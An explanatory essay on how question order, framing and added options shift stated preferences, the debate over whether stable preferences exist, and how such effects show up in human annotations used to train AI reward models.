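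Suppose a traveller starts at 0.5 on a hotel and reads one good review (s = 0.4) and one bad review (s = −0.4).

- Good then bad: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.70, then 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42.
- Bad then good: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30, then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58.

The same two reviews leave the traveller slightly against the hotel or slightly in favour of it, depending on which came last. If both reviews are good, with strengths of 0.4 and 0.2, the result is 0.76 in either order.

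*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found that, as predicted, the latest item had more influence when the evidence was mixed, even after training. The effect was larger when the items were further apart. In *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, people watched eight coloured beads come out of a hidden box and estimated how likely it was to be each of two boxes. Their final estimates for a box were higher when the beads supporting it came late, although the order of the beads carries no information. The paper instead attributes this to people giving too little weight to what they already believed.

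In the sound experiments the first number had the most influence, whereas here the last item does. One difference is that a suggested price is not evidence for or against anything. The model also predicts that the last item has the most influence when people revise their judgment after every item, but that the first does when they answer once at the end of a short, simple series. An app that asks for a new rating after every hotel photo may therefore get a different final opinion from one that asks only at the end.

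### The matching-answers test

The order of questions can change answers to opinion polls even when the earlier question supplies no new facts. In a December 2008 poll cited in *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory*, 88% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country when they had just answered a question about President George W. Bush's performance, compared with 78% otherwise.

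In 2014, Wang, Solloway and colleagues tested a prediction about question-order effects in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. When people answer two yes-or-no questions, the share who say yes to both plus the share who say no to both should be the same whichever question comes first, even if the two shares change. SADO's *Quantum Theory Predicts Answers in Surveys* (2014) gives the figures for a poll on whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy.

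| Asked first | Yes to both | No to both | Total matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 49% | 28% | 77% |
| Gore | 56% | 21% | 77% |

The prediction comes from a model that uses the mathematics of quantum theory, without assuming that the brain is a quantum computer. In its simplest form, the model represents a person's state of mind as an arrow of length 1 on a flat page. Each question has a yes axis and a no axis at right angles, and the second question's axes are rotated by an angle θ from the first's. The chance of a yes is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto the yes axis. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis for that answer. The chance that the next answer matches is then cos²θ, whether the first answer was yes or no. The angle is the same in both orders, so the total share of matching answers is too. The split between yes-yes and no-no can change with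 the order because it depends on the arrow's starting direction relative to the first question's axes.

The prediction needs no fitted parameters, which is rare in psychology. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report that it held across 70 national surveys, most with more than 1,000 participants. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) discusses a poll about the baseball players Pete Rose and Joe Jackson for which it clearly fails. Wang and Busemeyer attribute this failure to the background information that came with each question. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives stricter equations for the simplest kind of quantum model and gives an example of data that pass the matching-answers test but don't satisfy these equations.

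Passing the test doesn't establish the quantum account either, because the equality can hold without any quantum notions, as *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) argues. Suppose, for example, that 47.5% of people trust both men, 19.5% trust neither, 28% trust only Gore and 5% trust only Clinton. If 30% of those who trust only one man repeat their first answer, the results match the table exactly. Everyone in this hypothetical population has fixed opinions and answers the first question truthfully. A system could then rely on first answers and discount second ones, whereas in the quantum model answering the first question changes the state that the second question measures.

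### What a third option does

The logistic formula extends to any number of options. Each option's share is exp(u) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all the options shown. Dividing one share by another cancels the sum, so adding a third flight should not change the odds between the first two.

Suppose flight A costs $200 and takes nine hours, flight B costs $320 and takes five hours, and travellers split evenly between them. The table shows what the formula implies when we add a third flight, alongside invented figures that illustrate each named effect.

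| Third flight | Formula: A / B / third | Effect: A / B / third |
|---|---|---|
| $340, 5.5 hours (attraction) | 49% / 49% / 2% | 38% / 60% / 2% |
| $440, 3.5 hours (compromise) | 40% / 40% / 20% | 30% / 50% / 20% |
| $325, 4 hours 55 minutes (similarity) | 33% / 33% / 33% | 50% / 25% / 25% |

In the attraction effect, the new flight is worse than B in both respects, which makes B look better. In the compromise effect, B gains relative to A because the new flight makes B the middle option. In the similarity effect, the new flight is nearly a copy of B and takes most of its customers from B. A system that fitted the formula to the attraction row would put B ahead of A by 0.46, although the same travellers were indifferent between A and B before the new flight was added.

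Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky reported a compromise effect with real products in 1992. People split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 one. When a $470 camera was added, 22% chose the cheapest, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. In a model of fixed utilities plus random disturbances, adding an option can't raise another option's share, as it did for the middle camera, unless the disturbances depend on what else is shown. The similarity effect is the easiest to model, because it only requires the disturbances to be correlated for similar options.

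The attraction effect has a poor record of replication. In 2014, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts to produce it. The same year, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found that it appears mostly when numbers describe the options, and tends to vanish when people see pictures or try the products. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who had discovered the effect, replied that people must notice that the extra option is inferior and must not already have a strong preference between the other two. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge did find a large context effect with apartments described by numbers. Travel assistants also describe options by numbers, such as fares and flight times, so the effect is a greater concern in travel assistants than in most others.

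### Two travellers, one set of preferences

Adaptive systems choose each question based on earlier answers, so an order or position effect in the first answer can change the rest of the conversation. Suppose two travellers value business class somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 and have no more exact view. The assistant asks each whether they would take a certain business class seat over a 60% chance of first class and a 40% chance of coach. The traveller who sees the certain seat on the right takes it, while the one who sees it on the left declines.

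The assistant asks the first traveller about thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7. The traveller says no to both, which leaves a range of 0.6 to 0.7. The second traveller is asked about 0.3 and 0.45 and says yes to both, which leaves a range of 0.45 to 0.6. If the alternative is another flight worth 0.6, the assistant books business class for the first traveller and the other flight for the second. Both travellers answered every question after the first truthfully. They have only one question in common, so someone comparing their records would probably conclude that their tastes differ.

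Adaptive questioning also tends to ask about close calls, where a bias has the most effect. A bias of 0.5 turned an even split between two flights into 62% for one of them, but with a utility gap of 3 it raises the preferred flight's share only from 95% to 97%. Early answers can also change which options are shown. If they suggest that a traveller cares about speed, the assistant will show mostly fast, expensive flights, and near-copies of the best one may then take some of its share of the choices.

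### Counterbalancing, practice and fatigue

Researchers usually handle order effects by counterbalancing, or giving different respondents the questions in different orders. Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, had 781 Dutch patients with diabetes make nine choices with an opt-out and nine without. Some patients got the opt-out in the first half and others in the second, so the researchers could test whether the order mattered.

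Swapping left and right at random stops a position bias from favouring any option on average, but it doesn't recover the utilities exactly. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and the bias adds 2 to the utility of whichever option is on the right. A wins 95% of the time on the right and 27% on the left, an average of 61%, which the formula converts to a gap of only 0.45. With a bias as small as the annotators' 0.13, the error is negligible.

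Averaging also doesn't help when neither order gives the right answer. The mean of $5.56 and $3.65 for the 300-second sound is about $4.60, but that figure still depends on the numbers the students saw at the start. A counterbalanced average also describes a population, so it doesn't change which flight each traveller gets from their own sequence of questions. Asking one person in both orders is difficult because they may remember their first answer. A language model judge can start afresh each time, so *PRIMEAPE* could measure the reversals directly.

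Answers can also drift because respondents learn how the task works or get tired, regardless of what the earlier questions were about. When Ariely and colleagues had students price the same sounds three times, practice lowered the prices significantly between the first round and the second, but it did not close the gap between students who started from a high anchor and those who started from a low one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants answered their second dilemma faster than their first (34 seconds against 49 without the enforced delay), which could reflect either practice or impatience. Asking a few questions both early and late would help separate practice from fatigue, since practice should make answers more consistent and fatigue should make them less so.

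Tired respondents answer less consistently, and under the logistic formula, inconsistent answers make a preference look weaker. If a tired traveller answers at random half the time, a true utility gap of 1 is estimated as 0.47. A questionnaire that always asks about comfort last will therefore make comfort seem less important than it is. Counterbalancing solves this for a fixed questionnaire, because each topic comes early for some respondents. An adaptive system can shuffle its topics too, but it has to use earlier answers to choose its questions about the finest distinctions, so those questions come when the traveller is most tired.

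## Is there a stable preference beneath the answers?

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed utility lies beneath people's answers. A traveller might accept a business class seat on Monday and turn down the same offer on Thursday. They may have changed their mind, been tired on one of those days, or never had a view at all. The standard method treats all of these as random error around a fixed utility.

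### Constructed, discovered or distorted

On the constructed view, people work out a preference when asked for one. Slovic lists methods they use, such as starting from a number and adjusting it, going with the most important attribute, or ignoring whatever the options have in common. People use different methods for different questions and so arrive at different preferences. *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (Bettman, Luce and Payne, 1998) traces this to limited processing capacity, and *Behavioral Decision Research* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1992) treats judgments as constructed too.

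Slovic's claim that preferences are constructed is about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgery. It needn't apply to someone who has ordered the same coffee for ten years. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that research on construction may have gone too far, because people also have lasting dispositions, called inherent preferences. For example, a traveller with a bad back may be predisposed to like lie-flat seats before ever trying one.

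Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). He thought people have stable, coherent preferences but may not act on them in an unfamiliar task. With enough practice, and enough at stake, they find out which choices suit them and the biases fade. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, point out that the hypothesis seems to protect expected utility theory from experiments that contradict it, since a defender can always reply that the subjects hadn't had enough practice.

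A third group of researchers thinks that people have true preferences which biases distort, and that a suitable procedure could recover them. Kahneman and Tversky came close to this view in their 1979 paper on prospect theory, where they wrote that people normally correct inconsistent preferences once they notice them. Kahneman defended a looser version in emails to the economist Robert Sugden, who later published them in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (2024). He claimed that people often feel that one of their conflicting answers is closer to their "true self", typically the one they gave when calm, with time to reflect and a broadly worded question. On this view, people can pick the better answer themselves, without having to learn it from a market.

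Kahneman nevertheless rejected Plott's version. He compared it to a theory of vision that explains only illusions and takes accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue to distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on a clear day. If preferences work like this, a system can't simply subtract the bias and keep the rest, because the same process produces both.

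### Opinions that don't last between interviews

The political scientist Philip Converse suggested in 1964 that many survey answers do not reflect real opinions. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when coin tosses would have produced 10. Answers four years apart also matched about as well as answers two years apart, although one would expect a weaker match over the longer period if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority had firm opinions and the rest were giving non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion.

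The figure of 13 in 20 fits a population in which 30% always give the same answer and 70% toss a coin. It fits equally well if everybody has a fixed opinion and reports it correctly 77% of the time. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 for something like the second reading, and blamed vague questions for much of the instability. If the answers are yes or no, a third interview wouldn't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that 47.5% of people will answer the same way all three times. With four interviews the predictions differ slightly, at 39% for the first account and 36% for the second.

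John Zaller and Stanley Feldman suggested another explanation in 1992, that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Such people don't answer at random, but they have no single opinion to report. This explanation is close to the constructed view.

### Reasons for a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people would notice if someone swapped their choice. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials used a card trick to hand over the other one instead. People noticed in no more than 26% of these trials. In the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing a feature that only the substituted face had,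 such as earrings. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

The same group tried it with political attitudes before the 2010 Swedish election. Voters filled in a survey on issues that divided the left and right coalitions, and the researchers secretly altered each voter's answers to place that voter in the opposite camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and 92% accepted the resulting overall score.

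People who didn't mention the switch may still have had a preference to begin with. They may have slightly preferred one face and forgotten which, and some may have noticed the switch and been too polite to say so. A 2014 follow-up gives stronger evidence that preferences are constructed, because people who chose again between the same faces tended to favour the one they had been tricked into defending. So a traveller who accepts an assistant's summary of their preferences hasn't necessarily confirmed that it's accurate, and may come to agree with it because they accepted it.

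### What practice removes

If Plott's hypothesis is right, preference reversals should fade with experience, which experiments can test. Plott had looked for ways to make the reversals disappear long before he proposed it. In 1979, he and David Grether ran experiments that checked 13 possible reasons to dismiss the effect, including poor incentives and the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals remained.

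In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) gave 175 students practice trading a safe bet (an 81% chance of £4) and a long shot (a 19% chance of £18) in small-group markets. The median bid or asking price set the market price, and after each of six rounds the students learned that price and whether they had traded. At the end they chose between the two bets.

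| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average selling price minus buying price, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average selling price minus buying price, safe bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Chose the safe bet but asked more for the long shot | 49 students | 42 students |
| Chose the safe bet but bid more for the long shot | 39 students | 41 students |

Practice shrank the gap between buying and selling prices but hardly reduced the usual kind of reversal. The opposite kind, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, rose from 10 students to 19. Loomes and colleagues suggest that some of the price gap comes from bargaining habits, such as asking for more than a thing is worth. Students who do this in the market can lose a good sale, which gives them a reason to stop. A student who overvalues the long shot because the £18 prize catches their eye gets no such feedback.

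The shrinking gap isn't clear evidence of discovery either. In repeated auctions, people tend to move their bids towards the last market price, even when that price contains no information about what the item is worth to them. Loomes and colleagues controlled for this by looking at the price-setting traders, whose bids this tendency should not affect, and the gap still shrank. But in an ordinary market, an observer couldn't tell from a traveller's settled bids whether the traveller had discovered a preference or adopted one from other people.

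Reversals did soon disappear under harsher training, in which experimenters made inconsistent people trade in a circle and lose money each time. In one such study, people also became more consistent in hypothetical choices, such as those about seeing a grizzly bear. This shows that people can learn to be consistent, but not that they held those consistent preferences before the training. Loomes and colleagues add that people rarely face such a direct penalty outside of confidence tricks.

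Still, people can be quite consistent when they answer in one way, yet contradict those answers when they answer in another. Slovic reports that in 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a sum of cash to each pair of bets so that they could check people's choices against one another. Only 10% of the reversals involved choices that formed a cycle. In the other 90%, a single ranking could explain the choices, but the choices conflicted with the prices people gave.

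### Ten sessions on who should get a kidney

Converse's respondents may not have cared much about electric power. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, chose a question that people would take more seriously, asking which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients sometimes swapping sides and their features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

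In the second study, people gave the same answer at least 99% of the time in the three easy cases. In the three controversial cases, they departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Someone who chose by coin toss in all 20 presentations of a case would depart from their usual choice about 41% of the time, since the measure defines the usual choice as whichever patient the person picked more often.

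The ten sessions also allow a better test of Converse's two groups than his three interviews did. Fewer than half the participants always picked the same patient in a controversial case, but only eight or nine per case were less than 70% consistent. Most of the others had a clear leaning that they didn't always follow, which looks more like a weak preference than a non-attitude.

Careless clicking can't explain much of this instability. Participants had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They weren't rushing either, since the unusual answers took longer on average in all three controversial cases (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one of them). Answers were less stable when the two patients were closer in value, as estimated by a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each participant's answers.

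*Moral Change or Noise* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the design on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. The patients differed in up to eight features, including years of life gained, child dependents, drinking and past violent crimes. On average, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed them more often when they drew on more of the features, took longer to decide, or compared patients who were close in value.

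Keswani and colleagues take these links as evidence that the instability is more than random noise. But the link with close calls doesn't show this, because the logistic formula also predicts it from fixed utilities and random error.

Keswani and colleagues found better evidence that preferences really change. They fitted a separate model to each session's answers, and two models of the same person agreed less when more time had passed between the sessions. Fixed utilities with random error wouldn't produce that pattern. But the correlation between agreement and elapsed time was only −0.12, and the study lasted about two weeks.

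Comparing models from different sessions can also exaggerate the change. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73% for models of two different people. When the researchers simulated someone who followed one fixed rule perfectly, that person's models agreed on only 89%. More than half of the apparent disagreement within a person could therefore come from fitting a model to 60 answers. The models of different people contained less of this error because they used all of each person's sessions, so comparing 80% with 73% understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

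### A change of mind or noise?

Keswani and colleagues grouped the 404 participants by whether their repeated answers and their fitted models were stable. The 147 who were stable on both counts relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on, as did the 49 whose answers were stable but whose models changed. Another 55 changed their answers but gave the features much the same weights throughout. The remaining 153 were unstable on both counts and kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

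Predictive models did much worse on that last group. When the researchers trained a neural network on each person's own answers, the error rate for this group was 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. The difference was only 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers, but that model predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also grew as more questions passed since training. Part of the difference is unavoidable, because if someone picks their usual patient only 86% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 14% of the time.

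How a developer should handle the instability depends on its cause. Suppose a participant considers six features in the first session and two in the last. The early answers are the better guide if the participant was tired by the last session, but the later ones are better if the participant had worked out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations using the choices alone, even with several sessions per person, and they call this a basic limitation of learning preferences from choices. Boerstler and colleagues raise indifference as another possibility. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time and still be following a stable policy.

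To separate these explanations, researchers have to ask for reasons. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 people talked through their decisions, including cases taken from the earlier kidney study. Four changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant while explaining their view. One had ruled out the number of hours a patient could work, then found it hard to ignore "even though I said that shouldn't matter", because it seemed to show quality of life after the transplant. A model should probably follow this change of mind because the participant had a reason for it.

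Others were unstable for a reason that fits neither label. Six of the 20 lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and several wanted more information about the patients. Keswani and colleagues point out that people may fill in missing information with different assumptions on different days. If the card mentions "two dependents" and a participant imagines toddlers on Monday but teenagers on Thursday, their answer can change even though their values haven't. Researchers could fix this by stating the children's ages, but not by asking again.

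The interviews can't show how common each explanation is among the 404 survey participants. They were also a form of elicitation, and some of the four interviewees might never have changed their minds if nobody had asked them why.

### When two frames conflict

An assistant may have to act before anyone has settled which preferences are real. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine arriving at a theatre to see a play with $10 tickets. If they had lost a $10 bill on the way, 88% said they would still buy a ticket, but only 46% said they would buy another if they had lost a ticket they had already bought. In both cases, they would end up $20 poorer if they saw the play and $10 poorer if they missed it.

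Suppose someone has lost a $10 ticket to a play and their assistant can replace it. They say no when asked "Do you want to pay for a second ticket?" but yes when asked "You're $10 down today. Is the play still worth $10 to you?" What the assistant should do depends on whether there is a stable preference beneath these answers.

To find a person's true preference, Kahneman would ask them both questions and follow the answer they endorse. He recalled from informal trials that people who first said they wouldn't replace the lost ticket often changed their minds after considering the lost money, while those asked in the opposite order kept saying they would buy. He took this to mean that people considered the broader question a better guide to what they wanted. On that evidence, the assistant should buy the ticket.

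Under Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, neither answer is good evidence of what a person prefers until they have faced such decisions often enough to learn from them. The assistant could follow a regular theatregoer's settled choices, but people rarely lose tickets, so the hypothesis usually offers it no guidance.

People may construct a preference when asked, rather than recall one they already hold. In that case, the assistant should help the person form one, for instance by asking whether they have a fixed budget for going out or only care about the total in their bank account. Either could justify a decision. Slovic quotes a 1993 proposal that people who run valuation surveys should work as architects of values rather than archaeologists.

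In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a criterion that doesn't need a theory of underlying preferences. Option x is unambiguously better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the frame. Here the person buys in one frame and refuses in the other, so the criterion doesn't rank the two options. It can still rank them at other prices. If the person says yes to both questions at $5 and no to both at $15, the assistant knows what to do at those prices and lacks guidance only at some prices in between.

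Bernheim and Rangel's criterion is cautious because testing another frame can remove a ranking but never restore one. If a preference is very sensitive to wording, the criterion may leave almost nothing to act on. They therefore allow an analyst to discard choices when there is separate evidence that the person misunderstood the options. That would help with the cancer patients' survival figures, which some students misread, but not with the theatre example, where nobody has misunderstood anything.

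In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Sugden objected to the practice of correcting choices for errors to find the preferences behind them. They argued that it assumes an "inner rational agent" whose coherent preferences are hidden by psychological errors. But someone who reasons flawlessly can still feel differently about a cake at the front of the counter and the same cake at the back. That difference isn't a mistake, so correcting mistakes won't remove it. In the theatre example, paying twice for one play might annoy a person more than losing a banknote. Sugden's alternative is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. By that standard, the assistant should keep the ticket available and let the person decide, rather than buy it based on an inferred preference.

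In the emails, Kahneman replied that the person, not the analyst, selects the context that counts. Sugden answered that this works only if people have stable views about which context best expresses their true self, and such views would themselves be a hidden preference. Those views might also change with how someone asks about them. They agreed that this was largely an empirical question, but Kahneman's evidence for the theatre example was informal.

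Kahneman also accepted that his approach has limits. He recalled that people were "dumbfounded" when they saw their conflicting answers to the disease problem, and had no sense that either wording revealed their true preference. He concluded that in such cases there is no true preference. Most of McKenzie and colleagues' respondents who switched, however, thought switching was reasonable. A system can't use either reaction to choose between the answers.

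### What construction means for a system that asks

Carenini and Poole (2002), in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, were early to bring this debate to AI researchers. They distinguish between predicting what customers will buy, where a system should reproduce the conditions of the purchase, biases included, and helping someone make a good decision, where it should try to avoid those biases. A record of clicks can be useful for prediction but poor for decision support, because it reflects whatever shortcuts the person was using at the time. For example, a buyer who rules out every car above a certain price reveals a cut-off but not how much fuel economy they would trade for a lower price.

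Carenini and Poole also criticise the attempt to ask as few questions as possible, citing Chajewska, Koller and Parr's method, which needed only two to four questions in the prenatal testing problem. Even if the system's model exactly matches what a long interview would have produced, the patient hasn't had that interview. If people construct their preferences by answering questions, the patient has formed only part of the preference behind the recommendation, and may neither understand nor accept the recommendation. Carenini and Poole expect the problem to be worst in unfamiliar, complex fields such as medicine and finance. They didn't test this, but if they are right, a question can be worth asking even when no answer would change the recommendation and its expected value of information is therefore zero.

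A system that helps people form preferences also influences what those preferences are. The philosopher Douglas MacLean saw the same difficulty in informed consent, where a doctor who explains the options partly shapes what the patient will want. Slovic reports MacLean's view that the doctor should do this consciously, in a longer exchange than usual, and without dominating the patient, though MacLean offered no simple rules for it. Carenini and Poole suggest that a system could ask fewer questions and compensate with a detailed explanation of its advice. But any explanation describes the options in a particular way, so it can alter the preference it is meant to help the person complete.

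## How far do these effects reach into the human feedback that trains AI models?

Annotators who supply feedback for RLHF answer questions much like the ones in the earlier experiments. They pick the better of two responses or score one response out of 100. Researchers can't easily check whether these answers shift in the same ways, because they need the same person to judge the same thing twice, and most preference datasets contain only one judgment of each response by each annotator.

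### The same annotator, twice

Ghafouri and colleagues found two datasets that come close. In PRISM, people chat with language models and score the responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators score prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used a language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then paired prompts whose lists had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences.

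By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures probably overstate the problem. The responses as well as the prompts were identical in only 65 of the 136 PRISM cases, and an annotator can reasonably give different scores to different responses. In PluriHarms, four of the seven prompt pairs differ in ways that ought to affect the score, such as how graphic the requested violence is. In about 106 of the 240 cases, the annotator gave the more harmful prompt the higher score, as the researchers expected.

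The exact repeats are better evidence. In 44 cases, an annotator scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. One annotator gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. However, Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many exact repeats got similar scores, so we can't tell how often scores differ this much. PRISM also shows people several responses at once, so a reply's score may depend on the others on the screen.

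Three of the PluriHarms pairs make essentially the same request in different words, according to the researchers.

| Request | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Annotators whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
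| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the app example, more than a fifth of annotators changed their score by that much, but the changes went in both directions and the average hardly moved, which looks like random error. Only in the reactor example did scores tend to shift in the same direction, an effect that more data can't remove.

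Even there, the wordings may not be equivalent. One version is a request for steps to raise a reactor's reactivity while "ignoring alarms", and the other is for a plan to maximize its power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. An annotator might think the second came from an engineer. A single researcher judged which pairs were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a supplementary survey, with just 15 participants, that reused the app example alongside one other PluriHarms pair. They found a significant shift in only one of the two.

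### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish four kinds of answer and recommend treating each differently. They classified the 44 exact repeats themselves.

| Kind of answer | Example from PRISM | Cases | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: the annotator forms one on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
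| Measurement artifact: the task has gone wrong | A reply that only repeats the prompt, scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference, sometimes not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

These counts depend partly on how the researchers classified the cases. One of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores.

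Repeating questions also can't reveal whether annotators understand the instructions differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can answer consistently and still disagree with the other. A developer who saw only their labels might mistake this difference in interpretation for a difference in values.

### Do the labels change?

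To find out whether inconsistency affects the final labels, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each annotator a second, broader consistency score. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by type of harm, then divided the variation in an annotator's ratings within each group by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates similar harms similarly.

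Annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the average harm score. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points higher for harm on average than the less consistent half. The researchers also simulated small annotation projects by drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

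The 13.2-point gap is between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. An appendix reports that 17 labels flipped when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11%. The 18.6% figure is close to the rate for both counts combined (28 flips).

A high ratio also may not mean that an annotator is unreliable. Suppose a group contains five prompts about cruelty to animals, from teasing to torture. One annotator scores them all at 95, and another gives 30, 50, 70, 85 and 95. The second annotator looks less consistent but may be making finer distinctions. People who draw such distinctions will also tend to have lower averages, which could produce much of the correlation. Filtering them out would make the labels stricter without making them more accurate.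 Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, which they call an open question.

### Inattention and ordinary noise

A simpler explanation for erratic scores is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and vary with the type of content. That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, since someone can pass a check and later skim a dull exchange, as one would expect with greetings. Either way, screening out careless annotators in advance would be difficult, because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

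Another objection is that developers already have tools for noisy answers. They can add parameters to the Bradley–Terry formula for each annotator's reliability or each item's difficulty. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this works for some constructed preferences. If someone chooses response A in 75% of contexts, a model can treat that as a weak preference for A. But they argue that such a model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from one that depends on the wording.

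As with leading questions, the damage depends on whether the annotators' errors are in the same direction. Random scores for greetings average out and only waste some money. But if most annotators find one wording of a request more alarming than another, the reward model learns to treat that wording as harmful. A reliability parameter won't correct this because the annotators agree with one another.

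Checking for both problems is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 annotation project would cost another $250.

### Scores, comparisons and the word "better"

The annotation format can also change which response annotators prefer, as pricing and choosing did for gambles. In 2023, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover collected scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same pairs of responses. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the comparisons about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Ties probably account for some of this, because two responses can get the same score on a seven-point scale. But annotators also seemed to use different criteria, giving higher scores to dense responses but favouring accuracy in direct comparisons.

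The format also affected which training method appeared to work better. Models trained on comparisons beat models trained on scores when evaluators also made comparisons, but not when they gave scores. A developer who uses the same format for training and evaluation could therefore judge a model to be better only because the formats match.

Most developers now ask raters which response is better, and hardly any ask which is worse. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, suggest that this may affect what reward models learn. They had ten open reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the best thing ever?" In nine of the ten, scores differed more between mildly and very positive words than between mildly and very negative ones. When they asked for the worst thing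 ever instead, the pattern reversed on average, although only five of the ten models showed the reversal.

If reward models are poor at telling bad responses apart, training may be less effective at steering a system away from the worst ones. But the experiment doesn't show that the word "better" in the annotators' instructions is responsible. Questions about the best thing and the worst thing have different right answers, so a good reward model should score the words differently. A direct test would have one group of annotators pick the better response and another pick the worse one, then compare reward models trained on their answers.

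### What annotators think they are training

Annotators' answers can also depend on what they expect the AI system to do next. An annotator might prefer that a car overtake quickly if it drives competently, but not if it drives badly. Suppose overtaking saves a minute, which is worth 1 point, and a crash loses 100 points. If the annotator thinks the manoeuvre has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash, its expected value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 points. If they think the chance is 5%, its expected value is 1 − 5 = −4 points. The preference reverses even though the annotator's values are the same in both cases.

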